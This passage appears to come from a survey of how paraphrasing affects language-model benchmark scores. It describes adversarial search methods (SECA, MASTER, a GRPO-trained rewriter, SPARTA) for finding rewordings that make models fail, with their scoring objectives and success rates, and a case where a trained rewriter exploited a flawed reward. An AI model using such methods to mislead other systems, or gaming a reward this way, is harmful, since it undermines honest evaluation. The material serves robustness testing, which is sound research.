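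Scores fall further when models have to write the answers themselves. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, with fixed decoding, on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the team discarded any that shared 80 per cent or more of its words with the original. On MATH-500, GPT-4.1 scored 94.4 per cent on the original wording and 90.5 per cent on average over all wordings. On GSM8K, all 13 models did worse, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Some models improved on the other three benchmarks, including Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 49.2 to 52.4 per cent on MATH-500.

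Some of these drops may come from paraphrases that changed the question. People checked about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that both questions meant exactly the same thing in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The remaining 2 to 8 per cent is about as large as the average drops in maths. Faghih and colleagues also ran a stricter check with several judges and report that their conclusions stayed the same.

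### Half the variance

Romanou and colleagues report a figure that sounds much more dramatic, namely that altering the input can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variance of these scores in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance between questions is high if the model finds some questions easy and others hard. The variance within a question is high if the model gets some versions of it right and others wrong. If the model gets a share p of the versions right, this variance is p × (1 − p).

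In the table of five questions, the shares are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, which gives an average variance within a question of 0.125. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the wording accounts for 52 per cent of it. Yet the model scores 60 per cent in every wording, which shows that wording can account for half the variance without reducing accuracy.

The share is about half for most of the six open models in *Brittlebench*, which come from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But the alterations include typing errors, stray quotation marks and added personas as well as paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so the share includes random variation, and they describe the share as an upper bound.

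Paraphrasing alone lowered most models' accuracy only slightly. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways: with new words, with new syntax and freely. For seven of the eight models, even the kind of paraphrase that hurt a model most lowered its accuracy by no more than 1.2 points on average. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, lost 5.7 points. Typing errors and similar damage to words lowered the eight models' accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 points.

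No kind of paraphrase lowered the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models, and the kind that helped each model most raised its score by 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make a question easier by rewriting it in more standard language. This would fit the finding that texts become more predictable to GPT-2 after a model has rewritten them. If this explanation is right, studies that rely on automatic paraphrases will tend to underestimate how much rewording by people lowers scores.

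*Brittlebench* also reports less stable rankings than Lunardi and colleagues do, and much of the difference comes from how the two papers measure change. In *Brittlebench*, a single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings before and after paraphrasing agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark. *Brittlebench* counts a ranking as changed if any two of the six models swap places, but with 34 models, τ can still be 0.9 when 28 pairs swap places. *Brittlebench* also includes stray quotation marks and line breaks, which disturbed the order most.

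### Small and null results

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary paraphrasing raised the MMLU scores of five open models and lowered those of four. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote five free paraphrases per question, using questions from eight MMLU subjects. The changes ranged from −2.86 to +3.81 per cent of the original score, with an average close to zero. For a model that originally answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly, the largest increase would be about 1.5 percentage points. On BBQ, a test of social bias, paraphrasing only the background text changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.8 per cent.

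Chataigner and colleagues argue that such averages hide the effects of particular kinds of rewording. They also wrote paraphrases of five set types, such as formal style or a switch between active and passive. For Gemma 3 12B, switching the voice lowered accuracy in abstract algebra by almost 12 per cent, and synonyms raised it in econometrics by 5.6 per cent. These figures are uncertain, partly because a single subject has far fewer questions than the whole benchmark, so a few answers can change the result a lot. Human annotators also approved only 43 per cent of the voice changes that the automatic filter accepted. When no paraphrase passed the filter, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence, which reduces the measured effects.

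Li and colleagues tested more recent models and got a null result. They used ProtectionBench, which records how often a model helps a person or animal in little danger before protecting an object that faces greater damage. Its questions have no correct answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each question once, and two other models checked that the rewrite kept the meaning and all the conditions, which left 262 of the 285 questions. Four models then answered each rewrite four times at their lowest reasoning setting.

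| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Chose the person or animal, paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, so Li and colleagues found no reliable shift, but this doesn't prove that there was none. The interval for Jev, a model that picks between fixed options instead of writing text, is wide enough to allow a fall of 22 points. The test does rule out large changes in how often DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 make this choice. Because it measures choices, it can't show whether any of the models would get more factual questions wrong after a paraphrase.

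### Flips in both directions

When paraphrasing turns one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, the average stays the same. Faghih and colleagues looked for these flips by comparing the model's result for the original wording of a question with its most frequent result over all wordings. They also counted the questions where the result differed between any two wordings. For the factual questions, a result can be correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives their figures for GPT-4.1, in per cent.

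| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Mean accuracy | Most frequent result differs from the original one | Any two wordings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost less than a point of mean accuracy, but its results depended on the wording for 30 per cent of the questions. On GSM8K, marking GPT-4.1 on its most frequent result for each maths problem would have lowered its score by 0.4 points, although that result differed from the original one on 3.1 per cent of the problems. Assuming all these differences are between right and wrong, it lost about 1.75 per cent of the problems and gained about 1.35 per cent. Qwen3 1.7B's score on TruthfulQA stayed at 16.9 per cent, although its result changed on 23 per cent of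 the questions.

Lunardi and colleagues found the same instability in multiple-choice tests. On average, a model chose more than one option across the six wordings for 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), but among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79). Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 per cent, as they would if they ignored the question and always picked the same option, in which case rewording couldn't lower their scores.

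Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without long reasoning. The models were more accurate and more consistent when they reasoned, and larger models were more consistent than small ones, but a considerable number of answers still changed with the wording.

### The worst of several ordinary wordings

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustAlpacaEval, an early attempt to measure worst-case performance. It has ten ordinary rewordings of each query. In Romanou and colleagues' summary, Cao, Cai and colleagues argue that a model's worst performance over these wordings is a lower bound on what it can do, and more informative than the average. But an untested paraphrase could always turn out to be worse. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are a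 poor guide to current models.

Faghih and colleagues later measured the same thing with newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3. Worst-case accuracy was still below the score on the original wording. The gap was widest for models with mid-range accuracy and smaller, but still present, for the strongest. Best-case accuracy was higher than the original score, in some cases by 30 points.

They interpret best-case accuracy as roughly what a model knows but can't always retrieve. This may overstate what it knows, since a model that guesses will sometimes be right in one of several wordings. To draw out this knowledge, they told seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six gave more correct answers. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose only from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while its incorrect ones rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, because it declined to answer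 far less often.

The baseline for an adversarial search is worst-case accuracy over ordinary wordings, the share of problems a model solves in every wording. GPT-4.1 solved 94 per cent of GSM8K problems in their original wording, but its results differed between wordings for 15 per cent of the problems, so it solved at most 85 per cent in every wording. At least 9 per cent of the problems were therefore right in the original wording and wrong in some ordinary paraphrase. A search that made GPT-4.1 fail on 10 per cent of the problems it had originally solved would do hardly better than paraphrases written without any search.

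## Searching for a rewording that makes the model fail

When researchers collect ordinary paraphrases, it is a matter of luck whether the target model fails on any of them. A search uses the results for one batch of wordings to decide which wordings to try next. Most methods repeat the same steps:

1. A proposer, usually a language model, writes several rewordings of the question.
2. The target model responds to them, and each rewording gets a score for how badly the target does.
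3. An equivalence checker removes the rewordings that no longer ask the same question.
4. The search keeps the best of the remaining rewordings and passes them back to the proposer.

The search usually starts from the original question because it needs no equivalence check. After a few rounds, the proposer is rewording a rewording, and small shifts in meaning can add up. The checker should therefore compare each candidate with the original question, not with the wording it came from.

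The score depends on the access to the target model. With gray-box access, it can be the probability of a wrong answer. With black-box access, all rewordings that the target still answers correctly get the same score, so the proposer needs other guidance, such as the text of the answers.

Researchers also have to decide how many rewordings to try, and whether to write them all from the original question or take a few promising ones and reword them repeatedly. Repeated rewording can reach wordings that a single paraphrase would not produce, but it may get stuck on a poor early choice. Keeping several wordings after each round instead of one reduces that risk but takes more time and money.

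The simplest stopping rule is to end the search at the first wrong answer. This keeps the search short, but the target model might answer the same wording correctly if asked again. Searching until a wrong answer is likely takes longer but finds failures that recur more reliably.

### SECA step by step

SECA, the method of Liang and colleagues, applies this loop to multiple-choice questions. It scores each rewording by the objective described earlier, the log probability of the most likely wrong option. Each prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so if the most likely wrong option is B, the score is the log probability that the target model gives to "B" as the next token.

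The search starts with a list of N copies of the original question, which is also the best wording so far. Each round has four steps:

1. For every question in the list, the proposer writes M rewordings.
2. The search computes the target's score for each rewording and drops those that don't beat the best wording so far.
3. The equivalence checker compares the remaining rewordings with the original question and removes any that fail.
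4. The rewordings that pass join the list. The search keeps the N entries with the highest scores, and the top one becomes the best wording so far.

Liang and colleagues set both N and M to 3 and allowed up to 30 rounds, which makes at most 270 rewordings per question. The search was also meant to stop once the score passed a threshold, but they set the threshold to 1.0, and the score is a log probability, which can't be above 0. Every search therefore probably ran for all 30 rounds. One search took about two minutes.

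The proposer is GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. The program gives it the answer options and the correct answer and tells it to write an equivalent question, without saying that the aim is to mislead another model. To keep the proposer from writing the same sentence every time, the program assembles each instruction from random parts, such as a request for a "nuanced" rephrasing or a "clever" restatement. The proposer therefore only paraphrases, and the search moves towards wordings that make the model fail entirely because of how the rewordings are selected.

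The checker is GPT-4.1 mini, which is stronger and more expensive, so it is used only on rewordings that improve the score. It accepts a rewording if the two questions entail each other, the rewording omits nothing essential and adds nothing beyond what the original and its options contain, and the meaning and correct answer stay the same.

This order saves money but makes the checker's job harder. Changing the question's meaning is an easy way to make a wrong answer more likely, so rewordings that do this will tend to be more common among the high scorers than among all the proposals. If the checker accepts such a rewording by mistake, its high score helps it stay in the list and become the basis for later rewordings. Two human annotators rejected some of the rewordings that the checker had accepted.

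### One question through two rounds

Liang and colleagues publish a series of wordings that SECA found for the question "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" The table uses the original and three of these wordings. Its other wordings and all its probabilities are invented for illustration. In this example, the target's most likely wrong option is B, and N and M are both 2 to keep it short.

| Round | Wording | Probability of B | Result |
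|---|---|---|---|
| Start | What is the wild progenitor of maize? | 0.02 | Best so far |
| 1 | Which wild species is the ancestor of maize? | 0.03 | Passes the check and joins the list |
| 1 | What is the wild ancestor identified as the original source of corn? | 0.06 | Passes the check, new best |
| 1 | Where did people first grow maize? | 0.20 | Fails the check: a different question |
| 1 | What wild plant does maize come from? | 0.01 | Dropped without a check |
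| 2 | Which ancient species of plant is recognized as the primary progenitor of maize? | 0.15 | Passes the check, new best |
| 2 | What wild plant gave us corn? | 0.04 | Dropped without a check |
| 2 | Which wild species did Mexican farmers turn into maize? | 0.09 | Fails the check: adds information |
| 2 | Which wild species is maize descended from? | 0.05 | Dropped without a check |

After the first round, the list contains the wordings with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03. In the second round, "What wild plant gave us corn?" scores 0.04, which is better than the second entry, but the search drops it because a new wording has to beat the best one. After two rounds, the list contains the wordings at 0.15 and 0.06.

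When the probability of B is 0.15, the target model will still usually choose the right option. But if it answers 30 times with random sampling, the chance that it picks B at least once is 1 − 0.85³⁰, or about 99 per cent. With the original wording, where the probability of B is 0.02, that chance is already 45 per cent.

The real series also shows how meaning can drift. Its last wording is "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" This drops the word "wild" and adds "historical" and "modern". Someone choosing between four options would probably still give the same answer, but the two questions don't mean exactly the same thing.

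### How often SECA succeeds

Liang and colleagues used only MMLU questions for which every target model gave the correct letter the highest probability, which left 347 questions in 16 subjects. An attack succeeds if the target model picks a wrong option and GPT-4.1 judges that its explanation is false or misrepresents the question. Each question gets 30 trials and counts as successfully attacked if at least one succeeds. The original question has only one wording, so its 30 trials must be repeated answers to that wording. Liang and colleagues appear to have tested the rewordings found by the search in the same way.

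On a subset of 218 questions, SECA had a higher success rate within 30 trials than the unchanged questions did: 81.24 against 63.52 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 80.29 against 48.20 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, and 36.86 against 10.19 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

These figures are hard to interpret on their own because a model that rarely errs can still err once in 30 answers. Liang and colleagues also give results by subject for the full set of questions, including the chance that a single answer fails. The table shows their figures averaged over the 16 subjects, in per cent.

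| Target model | Original, 1 answer | SECA, 1 answer | Original, 30 answers | SECA, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 23 | 47 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 29 | 56 | 83 |
| Llama 2 13B | under 1 | 6 | 11 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | under 1 | 17 | 7 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 13 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | under 1 | 18 | 1 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | under 1 | 25 | 5 | 35 |

The most convincing results are for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. They almost never failed on the original questions, even in 30 answers, so random variation can't explain their failures on the rewordings the search found. For the two Llama 3 models, a large share of the failures within 30 answers would have happened anyway, so the single-answer rates are a better measure of what the search added.

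Liang and colleagues didn't test the same number of ordinary rewordings, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the search.

They did compare SECA with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method that appends tokens to a prompt and uses gradients to improve them. GCG succeeded on 0.6 to 9.9 per cent of the questions, fewer than the unchanged wording did. The gibberish it first appended made the chosen wrong letter much less likely, and 300 optimisation steps didn't fully reverse the drop. Its prompts were also incoherent, and the checker rejected at least 96 per cent of them.

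SECA's rewordings were longer than the originals in most subjects and had a more varied vocabulary in nearly all of them. Liang and colleagues suggest that this variation may hide the point of the question. But they asked the proposer for styles such as "linguistically rich" and "sophisticated", so its rejected rewordings may be just as long and varied. To show that length or vocabulary contributes to failure, they would have to compare the selected rewordings with the rejected ones.

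The score also limits which models SECA can attack. A reasoning model writes text of unpredictable length before it answers, so SECA has no fixed position at which to look up the probability of "B". Liang and colleagues leave such models to future work.

### MASTER: searching with answers alone

MASTER (Math Stress Tester) avoids this problem because it needs only the target's answers. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, describe it as a conversation between a rewriter and a verifier, both language models. The rewriter is told to keep the core meaning and the answer and, unlike SECA's proposer, to write a version that other models are more likely to get wrong.

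The target model tries to solve the rewritten problem. The verifier then checks whether the rewrite changed the original's meaning and whether the target's answer differs from the correct one, and returns one of four verdicts, one for each combination. The search succeeds only if the meaning is the same and the answer is wrong. Otherwise the rewrite, the target's answer and the verdict become part of the conversation. The rewriter writes a short note on what to change and tries again.

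Five of these conversations run in parallel, each with up to three rewrites, so each problem is rewritten at most 15 times. All five stop as soon as one succeeds. The conversations don't share information, which makes them less likely to all follow the same bad idea.

In one published example, Marie spends $50 on a chicken meal, milk, apples and some boxes of pizza. The other items cost $33 and a box of pizza costs $8.50, so the correct answer is two boxes. The first rewrite only changed the order of the items, and the target solved it. The second added bottles of water and a discount, and the verifier classified it as a different problem. In the third, Marie picks up three bottles of water and returns them before she pays. The target still subtracted the cost of the water from her $50 and answered that she had bought five boxes of pizza.

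The third rewrite isn't a rewording under the definition of semantic equivalence used so far, because the water is new information. SECA's checker would have to reject it, but MASTER's verifier tests only whether the core meaning has changed, and the rewriter's instructions allow distractions. Other successful rewrites are closer to plain rewording. In one problem, John looks after 10 dogs and spends half an hour a day on each. After a rewrite that moved "each dog" to the end of its sentence and pointed out that a week has seven days, Llama 3.2 1B didn't multiply by 10 and answered 3.5 hours a week instead of 35. Hou and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of rewrite in their success rates.

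The success rate, called the test failure rate, is the share of initially solved problems that a target model then failed in some rewritten version. The tests used 300 solved problems per model from GSM8K and all the solved problems from MATH-500. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-32B was both the rewriter and the verifier, and the targets used fixed decoding.

| Target model | Failure rate on GSM8K | Failure rate on MATH-500 |
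|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.0% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 45.8% |

Larger models failed less often. On GSM8K, the failure rates were 22 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, 25 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and 27 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, these rates rose to between 29 and 35 per cent.

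Hou and colleagues also ran the search on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, with GPT-5 as both rewriter and verifier. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large reasoning model, failed on 6 of the 26 problems (23 per cent) it had solved before rewording. Reasoning therefore doesn't fully protect a model against this kind of search, although six problems are too few for a precise estimate.

The success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. With ten conversations of up to five rewrites each, it rose from 78 to 97 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and from 64 to 88 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Most of the gain came from the first five conversations and the first three or four rewrites in each. A lower failure rate from MASTER may therefore just mean that the search stopped earlier.

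To find out how many failures come from repetition alone, Hou and colleagues gave two models the original problems as many times as MASTER had queried them. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B gave at least one wrong answer on 68 per cent of the problems and the distilled DeepSeek model on 39 per cent, compared with MASTER's rates of 94 and 62 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours repetition, because the repeated answers used random sampling while MASTER's figures come from the run with fixed decoding.

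They then tested both models on the successful rewrites five more times, now with random sampling. Llama 3.2 1B got 47 per cent of these answers right on GSM8K, and the DeepSeek model 54 per cent. On average, the rewrites counted in the table as model failures led to wrong answers from these two models only about half the time.

GSM-Plus, a fixed collection of altered GSM8K problems that people helped to write, involves no search, but it produced more failures than MASTER when both had the same number of attempts. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the failure rates were 84 per cent with GSM-Plus and 62 per cent with MASTER. The GSM-Plus runs also used random sampling, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, it isn't clear that searching with feedback from one target model finds more failures than using a varied set of alterations prepared in advance. Hou and colleagues, like Liang and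 colleagues, didn't test an equal number of ordinary paraphrases.

Rewordings that mislead one model don't always mislead another. Of the rewrites that misled the distilled DeepSeek model, 73 per cent also misled Llama 3.2 1B, but only 18 per cent of those found for Llama misled DeepSeek. Hou and colleagues conclude that failures transfer from strong models to weak ones. However, Llama 3.2 1B gets 55 per cent of GSM8K problems wrong in their original wording, so it would have failed on many of these problems without any rewriting.

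### Training a model to write the rewordings

SECA and MASTER run a new search for every question. The alternative is to train the rewriter, so that it learns which kinds of wording make the model fail and can reword a new text in one attempt.

In 2024, Kassem and Saad searched for rewordings that make text classifiers fail, using a method called TPRL. They trained a paraphrasing model with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. The reward was higher when the paraphrase confused the classifier and when the paraphrase and the original text implied each other.

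In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite English sentences to make them harder to translate. They targeted two systems translating into Italian, NLLB and one from Helsinki. Another model, CometKiwi, estimated the quality of each translation on a scale from 0 to 1.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares several rewrites of the same sentence with each other. If rᵢ is the reward for rewrite i, its advantage is

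Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For example, four rewrites with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first rewrite more likely and the last one less likely. Because each rewrite is compared only with other rewrites of the same sentence, it doesn't get a high advantage just because the original sentence was hard to translate.

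The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Weight | Value before weighting | Shortcut it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation difficulty | 1.0 | 5 × the fall in estimated translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2 | None, since this is the goal |
| Similar meaning | 0.8 | +0.5 if a similarity score is at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 | Writing about something else |
| Acceptable English | 0.5 | −1 to 1, from a classifier trained on acceptable and unacceptable sentences | Malformed sentences |
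| Similar length | 0.4 | Highest for the same number of words; −2 for less than half or more than double | Padding |
| Few errors | 0.2 | 1 − 2 × log(1 + number of errors), at least −2 | Typing and grammar mistakes |

Zogaj and colleagues report no experiment that removed a single term, so the last column gives each term's purpose, not its measured effect. They did try two variations that show how sensitive the training is to the reward. In an earlier version, the similarity term kept rising as the rewrite got closer to the original. The model then made only minimal edits and its output deteriorated sooner, so they switched to a simple pass mark.

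The other variation measured difficulty with Sentinel, a model that predicts how hard a text will be to translate from the English sentence alone. The rewriter learned to exploit a weakness in Sentinel by producing very long single sentences. Sentinel rated these as the hardest of all, but the estimated quality of their translations was slightly higher than for the original texts (0.66 against 0.63).

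Their best rewriter was trained using the average estimated quality from both translation systems. This average fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on WMT25, which the rewriter had trained on, and from 0.74 to 0.54 on WMT24, which it hadn't seen. Llama 3.1 8B with the same instructions but without this training left quality almost unchanged, at 0.64 on WMT25 and 0.76 on WMT24, so asking for a text that is hard to translate wasn't enough.

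Ten native speakers of German then rated the quality of German translations of 50 of the WMT25 texts on a scale from 1 to 100. Translations of the originals averaged 56.5, and translations of the rewrites averaged 41.3. The raters also found the rewritten English a little less natural (60.0 against 67.1) and slightly less grammatical (67.1 against 69.8). The training didn't use German, so the effect isn't limited to weaknesses in translating into Italian.

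All these results come from the rewriter after 2,000 training steps. With further training, translation quality kept falling, but the rewrites became useless. At 3,000 steps, it rewrote a sentence about Guinness losing its cool as "high-five" repeated seven times, even though the reward still included terms for meaning, grammar and length. By 3,500 steps, "high high" occurred 1,965 times in the output. Researchers who use this method have to watch for repetition and stop training in time.

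The reward also allows changes of meaning. A rewrite that falls below the similarity threshold loses 0.8 points after weighting, but an extra fall of 0.16 in estimated quality makes up for the loss. A rewrite can also change the meaning and stay above the threshold. For example, one original describes Meghan's rebranding as an "attempt to flog poshness to the little people", meaning to sell them luxury. The rewrite calls it "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which means joining them instead.

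Changing a sentence's meaning does limited damage in translation, because CometKiwi and the human raters compared each translation with the rewritten sentence and could still identify a bad one. If a question has a fixed correct answer, though, changing its meaning could make the target's "wrong" answer right. A rewriter trained this way for questions would need a stricter check that the meaning stays the same, and the raters here didn't judge whether it had.

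### Searching among sentence vectors

Adversarial images are easy to search for because an image can be changed in small steps, which text doesn't allow. To make small steps possible, *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) turns the whole sentence into a list of numbers, changes the numbers slightly and turns them back into a sentence.

They use SONAR, a text autoencoder. Its encoder converts a sentence into a vector, and its decoder converts a vector into a sentence. If training has gone well, nearby vectors decode to sentences with similar meanings. The search can move through the vector space in arbitrarily small steps, although the decoded sentence will still change by whole words.

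The targets are models that receive an image and a request such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" and mark the matching part of the image. Zinkovich and colleagues score the result by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the marked and correct regions divided by the area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1, and two regions that don't overlap score 0.

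SPARTA encodes the original request as a vector and draws random vectors around it. The decoder turns each one into a sentence, and the target marks the image in response. Lower overlap gives a higher reward. Reinforcement learning then moves the centre of the next batch towards the vectors with the highest rewards and adjusts how widely the vectors spread. A penalty that grows with the squared distance from the original vector keeps the search close to it. After each round, SPARTA decodes the new centre and saves the resulting sentence.

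The search loop uses distance in the vector space instead of an equivalence checker, which can't guarantee that a sentence is a valid paraphrase. Zinkovich and colleagues therefore filter the saved sentences after the search ends. They count a success only if a language model gives the sentence full marks as a paraphrase and the sentence passes two further automatic checks.

The SPARTA experiments covered six versions of three models (LISA, LISA++ and GSVA), with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and used 300 examples from each of two datasets. For comparison, the language model Qwen3-32B simply paraphrased the same requests. This comes closer to a baseline of ordinary rewordings than anything in the experiments with SECA or MASTER. On the LLMSeg-40k dataset, the plain paraphrases reduced the overlap by at least 10 per cent for 19 to 25 per cent of the examples, depending on the model, while SPARTA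 did so for 24 to 45 per cent. SPARTA's rate was roughly double that of the plain paraphrases for five of the six models, and only a little higher for LISA++.

A success here is much weaker than a wrong answer to a question. If the overlap falls from 0.80 to 0.72, it has dropped by 10 per cent, but the target model may still have marked the right object.

On the other dataset, ReasonSeg, SPARTA wasn't always the most successful method. A method that asks a language model to improve its paraphrases over several attempts succeeded against LISA++ on 32 per cent of the examples, while SPARTA succeeded on 23 per cent. When Zinkovich and colleagues used the most damaging paraphrase from any of the methods, they succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter LISA model on 69 per cent of the ReasonSeg examples, compared with 41 per cent for SPARTA alone. The methods evidently find different failures,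 so a model that withstands one search may still fail under another.

### Choosing a search method

The methods differ in what they require and in what tends to go wrong.

| Method | Access to the target | Queries to the target | Fluency | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECA | Probabilities of the answer options | Up to 270 rewordings per question | About as predictable to GPT-2 as the originals | Meaning drifts over many rounds |
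| MASTER | Answers only | Up to 15 per problem, 4 to 12 on average | Readable but often wordy | Adds distracting information |
| Rewriter trained with GRPO | Translations during training, none afterwards | None for a new text, after 2,000 training steps | Slightly less natural than the originals, according to human raters | Repeats a few phrases or changes the meaning |
| SPARTA | The marked image for each request | One for every sampled sentence in every round | Grammatical but sometimes unnatural | Produces sentences that aren't valid paraphrases |

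The reported success rates don't show which method is best, because the papers use different targets, tasks and definitions of failure. Comparing the methods requires testing several on the same questions, as Sharma and colleagues did with questions about documents.

For multiple-choice questions and a model with visible probabilities, SECA has the most informative score, and its checker has the strictest rules about added information. MASTER suits reasoning models and models that return only text, but researchers who want to study rewording alone would have to forbid distractions in its instructions. Training a rewriter is worthwhile when there are thousands of texts to reword. SPARTA needs a target whose output can get gradually worse, as a marked region can. If the target gave only right or wrong answers, most of the sampled sentences would earn the same reward, leaving little information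 to guide the search.

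## Checking that the reworded question still asks the same thing

If a rewording changes what a question asks, a different answer from the target model isn't a failure and may be correct. Every success rate therefore depends on how well the researchers checked that the rewordings kept the original meaning. The table shows four candidate rewordings of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" The first three come from Liang and colleagues, and the last is invented.

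| Candidate | Correct answer | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 12 | Yes |
| What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | 8 | No |
| In the equation 24 = 2p, what is the value of the expression 2p? | 24 | No |
| How many months are there in a year? | 12 | No |

A model that answers 8 to the 3p question is right, but a program that still marks answers against 12 records a failure. Checking that both versions have the same correct answer isn't enough either, since the question about months has the same answer as the original but asks something different. A model that got the months question wrong would have made a real mistake, but not on a rewording of the original.

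### Similarity scores

The automatic test that takes the least compute uses an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Researchers set a threshold and accept every rewording that scores above it.

An embedding model will probably give the 3p question a higher score than the "doubling" version, which shares fewer words with the original. If it does, no threshold can accept the good rewording and reject the bad one.

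Early synonym attacks relied on such thresholds. TextFooler accepted a synonym if its vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's vector, and a similar method, GeneticAttack, required 0.75. In Morris and colleagues' survey of both methods, GeneticAttack, despite its stricter threshold, averaged 2.70 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, while TextFooler averaged 3.28.

They then looked for thresholds at which people would, on average, agree that the meaning was the same, and settled on a cosine similarity of 0.9 for single words and 0.98 for whole sentences. Together with a grammar checker, these thresholds cut TextFooler's success rate to under 20 per cent. The threshold for words mattered most. Without it, the success rate against BERT rose to between 53 and 87 per cent, depending on the dataset, while removing the grammar checker added less than 2 percentage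 points.

The lost successes must have included some valid rewordings as well as invalid ones, because a sentence threshold of 0.98 would probably rule out the "doubling" question too.

Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler's apparent lead over GeneticAttack came from its looser rules. When both followed the same strict rules on film reviews, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0 per cent against 10.6 per cent), so a higher success rate may only reflect a weaker check. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* adds that methods using WordNet, a database of synonym sets, ignore differences in sense between the words in a set.

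### Entailment and lists of criteria

A stricter test requires each wording to entail the other, which is easiest to see when the question is whether a statement is true. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) ask language models whether mathematical theorems hold, first in a standard wording and then in paraphrases by GPT-4o, which they instructed to preserve the exact logical content.

One theorem is that a number which divides both m and n also divides m + n. GPT-4o reworded this to claim that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" of the two numbers. The rewording adds the converse, which makes it false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Models that called the paraphrase false were right, but the test marked them wrong.

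Thomas and Thomas audited 15 paraphrases that changed a logical connective and found that seven wrongly turned a one-way claim into a two-way one. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3) failed on 22 per cent of the paraphrases of this type. Excluding the seven faulty paraphrases lowered the failure rate to about 11 per cent.

People don't always agree on such cases either. Two annotators who judged 30 of the items reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 and had to settle the remaining cases by discussion. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

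κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

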